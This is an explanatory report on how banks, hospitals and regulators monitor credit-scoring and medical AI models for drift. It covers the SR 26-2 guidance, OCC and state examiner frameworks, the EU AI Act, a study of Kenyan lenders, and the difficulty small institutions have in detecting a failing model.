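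The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. In a footnote, they add that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but could do so if a bad model had led to reckless lending, by which time the bank may already have made the loans.

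### What changed from the 2011 guidance

The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new text sets no fixed interval, so the timing depends on the model, its data and how often it changes. The older approach already included outcomes analysis and independent review. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the revision as replacing most of the 2011 text with an approach based on materiality.

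The OCC had begun to relax its position some months earlier. In October 2025, as part of a package for community banks, it announced that it would not give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly the bank validated its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC also clarified that its guidance did not require community banks, which it defines as those with less than $30 billion in assets, to validate models every year.

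In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook. SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring to replace them. A small bank looking for federal advice on monitoring a scorecard now has general principles written mainly for much larger banks.

### Language models and the promised request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act with some independence) because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing. It covers a neural network that estimates the risk of default, but not a language model that summarises an application for a loan officer, even if the officer relies on the summary. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools.

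In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argues that banks are still obliged to confront the risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to sort out many of the problems on their own.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July CRA still described the request as planned, and as of early December 2026 it is not known to have appeared. The FDIC has issued a different request about its examinations of banks' IT systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. That request mentions AI but is mainly about cybersecurity.

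Without waiting for the request, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun by June to ask banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to say whether they had "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October, regulators also wanted to know how banks monitor and approve the actions of AI agents and how they could shut the agents down.

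On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence", which the US government adopted in October for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the name doesn't imply an unusually capable system. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what a failure could cause rather than how sophisticated the technology is. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

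The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, "high", according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). After an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent check that it has put things right. Borrowers with wrong Equifax scores waited years for individual notices, so this would be an improvement if banks did it promptly.

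For language models, the OCC encourages tests that account for changing behaviour and different answers to similar prompts, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The OCC's framework also suggests that banks consider whether a vendor must warn them before changing a model, though it only guides examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. Hospitals using AI scribes would benefit from contracts that require the same warning.

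### State examiners and lenders that are not banks

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). They also regulate many non-bank lenders. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a common framework for examining how these firms use AI. It contains opening questions, a list of documents to request and a worksheet for rating the risk of each use. Supplements for non-bank firms cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026).

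This framework is also optional, and each state decides how much of it to adopt. National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026) reports that Alabama will use it in scheduled examinations from 2027 and has told its banks in a letter to expect questions about AI. The letter adds no reporting duties.

Some states go further than federal guidance. Michigan's financial regulator expects the firms it supervises to have a written AI programme and to avoid inaccurate or arbitrary decisions. Connecticut's banking department plans to review firms' AI systems and governance. Both examples come from Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A small lender in either state may therefore face closer questions about its models than federal guidance alone would suggest.

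### Medical devices after they go on sale

In the US, the FDA's general device rules apply to software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer must normally report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties.

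These rules depend on someone connecting the harm with the software. If a detector and a radiologist both miss a bleed, the radiologist may never suspect the detector. A gradual fall in positive predictive value, like the one in the VHA's risk score, is even less likely to lead to a report, because there is no single event to describe.

Dolin and colleagues note that FDA guidelines on medical software emphasise continuous evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. However, they cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

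The figure counts published plans, so it doesn't show how many manufacturers actually monitor their products. A manufacturer might publish a plan and neglect it, or track its product's performance without publishing one. The figure also excludes unregistered models, which can include those a health system builds for itself. Still, it suggests a hospital shouldn't assume the manufacturer is monitoring for drift.

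In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request doesn't require manufacturers or hospitals to do anything.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more binding. It classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The deployer, which uses the system, must monitor it in line with the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

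A deployer with reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital covered by the Act would therefore have a legal duty to stop using a faulty detector, whereas an American hospital mostly relies on its own policy. The Act treats banks more lightly on monitoring, because they meet the deployer's duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

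The Act as adopted set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for credit scoring and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

### How lenders in Kenya keep their models up to date

Regulations reveal little about the daily work of credit staff. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) examines that work in Nairobi between February and November 2025. Mwesigwa observed staff at four startups and at banks, and the study includes 32 interviews with 30 people, including data scientists, bankers and regulators. One startup, which the researchers call Moonshot, had at least 15 models, and one large bank had at least 25.

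Digital lenders in Kenya often start a borrower on a small limit and raise it over time. A data scientist at a large bank said the bank found that customers had worked out how to raise their limits by using their accounts more. To limit this effect, the bank now weights the credit bureau's score at 85% and its own score at 15% in the final score. If both scores use the same scale, a customer who raises the bank's own score by 100 points raises the final score by only 15. The bank also checks what the customer can afford.

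This kind of gaming causes concept drift, because a busy account no longer implies the same risk once customers know that activity raises their credit limit. It also changes the inputs, so a population stability index might show that account activity has risen. But the index cannot show whether customers are earning more or moving the same money back and forth.

Moonshot looks for suspicious patterns in how people use their phones, such as one device being used for 20 loan applications in ten days under four phone numbers. But Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that many rural and low-income Kenyans share phones, so a lender using this check may mistake several honest borrowers for one dishonest one.

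A data scientist at a large bank said the bank updated its behavioural models, which score existing customers, once a month. Moonshot updated its models less regularly and relied more on its understanding of borrowers' psychology, which came partly from surveys and focus groups. It had learned from the failure of its first model, which relied mainly on how much money passed through an applicant's accounts. Only about 20% of borrowers repaid. Staff had expected people with high cash flow to repay small loans easily, but many were borrowing from five or six lenders and didn't mind the small penalties for paying late.

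The staff quoted on drift describe updates and judgement rather than formal tests, though their firms may have run some. Frequent updates make sense for loans of 7 or 28 days, because the lender knows within weeks whether borrowers repaid. But a bank that refits its model every month without comparing the old predictions with repayments won't learn whether the old model had gone wrong or whether the new one is better.

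To judge their models, staff mostly used the Gini coefficient, which is another way of expressing the AUROC:

Gini = 2 × AUROC − 1

One bank's data scientist considered a Gini of 0.6 good for existing customers and 0.3 decent for new ones, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.65. A product manager complained that scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85 still led to default rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues suggest that a Gini that high should normally mean default rates of 3% to 6%, and that the true Gini was probably much lower.

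The default rates alone don't support that conclusion. The Gini measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so the same Gini can occur with almost any default rate. In a market where a quarter of new borrowers default, even an excellent ranking leaves a high default rate if the lender approves nearly everyone. To find the cause, the bank would have to recalculate the Gini on the loans it made and compare predicted with actual defaults.

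Some problems were in the records. Kenyan phone companies reassign unused numbers, and one engineer described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people. A number's new owner can inherit a previous owner's default. The Hustler Fund, a government lending scheme with 26 million borrowers, did not report its defaulters to credit bureaus. A lender that took its outcome labels from the bureaus would have missed many bad loans, even if it updated its model every month.

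### Who watches, who holds the data and who can stop the model

Someone who notices a problem needs data to confirm it and the authority to act. The data and the authority often belong to different organisations, as the table shows for some common American arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who should monitor | Who holds the data | Who can stop or repair the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with its own credit model | The bank | The bank has inputs, scores and repayments | The bank can do both |
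| Lender that buys a credit score | The lender for its own decisions, the bureau for its code | The bureau has the credit files, the lender has repayments | The lender can stop using the score, but only the bureau can repair it |
| Hospital with a closed commercial detector | The manufacturer for the product, the hospital for local use | The hospital has scans and diagnoses, the manufacturer has the model and its training data | The hospital can stop using it, but only the manufacturer can repair it |
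| Hospital that runs its own copy of an open model | The hospital | The hospital has prompts, outputs and patient records | The hospital can do both |

In the second and third arrangements, neither side can easily compare the model's workings with the outcomes. A bureau may notice a coding error without knowing which loans it affected, and the lender that sees the defaults cannot see the code. After its 2022 error, Equifax had to promise Pennsylvania that it would test code changes better, which makes the company that can see the code responsible for that check.

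Reviewers also need authority within their organisation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes. Michigan's governance committee had enough standing to switch off the sepsis alerts. An analyst who reports to a manager whose bonus depends on loan volume probably lacks the standing to make similar changes.

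Under the OCC's framework for examiners, as National Law Review summarises it, a person supervising an AI system needs the information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does. Clicking a button to approve every output is not meaningful oversight. The experiments on automation bias suggest that authority alone isn't enough, since doctors who were free to reject wrong advice often followed it.

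Stopping a credit model is harder than turning off a sepsis alert, because a hospital ward can return to ordinary care, while a lender that automates nearly all its decisions needs another way to make them. It could keep the previous model ready or send a limited number of applications to staff. The OCC suggests fallback procedures and automatic "circuit breakers" for AI agents, which would also suit a scoring model. For example, a lender could agree in advance to return to its old model if early missed payments were 30% above the predicted number for two months in a row. The agreed threshold would make it harder for managers to explain away a bad month.

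A bank's control over a vendor depends heavily on its contract. Federal regulators proposed new guidance on vendors in 2026, with comments due by 16 November. The guidance would replace a 2023 text and, like SR 26-2, would not be enforceable, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). To get logs, notice of changes or the right to test, a bank would still need them in its contract.

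### Flexible rules and small institutions

The OCC (2026) says the new approach is meant to reduce unnecessary burden and concentrate examinations on real risks. There is some evidence that detailed guidance can backfire. The Paypers reports that the regulators found banks had often read examples in the 2023 vendor guidance as requirements, and that some had applied the same heavy oversight to every supplier.

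Small loan numbers are another reason for flexibility in how often banks validate their models. Suppose a small bank makes 400 loans a year and expects 3% of them, or 12, to default. If the true risk rises by half, the bank should expect 18 defaults. But it would see 18 or more in about 6% of years even if the risk hadn't changed. An annual validation would cost the bank money and often fail to show whether its model had deteriorated.

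Small hospitals have the same difficulty. If bleeds were as common as at Stanford, a hospital that scans 1,000 heads a year would take about 11 months to collect the 155 confirmed bleeds needed to test a detector's sensitivity in the earlier example. It would take longer if bleeds were rarer.

But leaving small institutions to monitor models alone is risky. If 200 such banks buy the same model, they make 80,000 loans a year and expect 2,400 defaults. If defaults rose by half, the total would reach 3,600, while chance would typically move it by only about 50. Anyone who held all the records would easily see the problem, but each bank could barely detect it from its own. SR 26-2 leaves monitoring to individual banks and generally excludes the small ones.

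Some politicians object to the wider relaxation of bank supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to reverse policy changes that limit examiners' powers, though mainly because of cyber threats, according to FedScoop. Restoring those powers would not by itself solve the problem of small numbers, because an examiner who visits one small bank sees the same 12 or 18 defaults as the bank does.

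Vendors are in the best position to pool results, since they sell the same model to many customers. Regulators could ask them to collect outcomes from all those customers and publish the ratio of observed to predicted events. Vendors have an interest in a good result, so somebody independent would need to check the figures.

Pooling can also hide a fault at a single site, as it did when drift was simulated in a breast cancer model at four sites. A small hospital would still need some local checks, such as confirming that its inputs arrive in the right units and rereading a sample of scans. These checks take far less work than a full validation, and they can reveal a gross fault even when there are too few cases to measure a modest decline.
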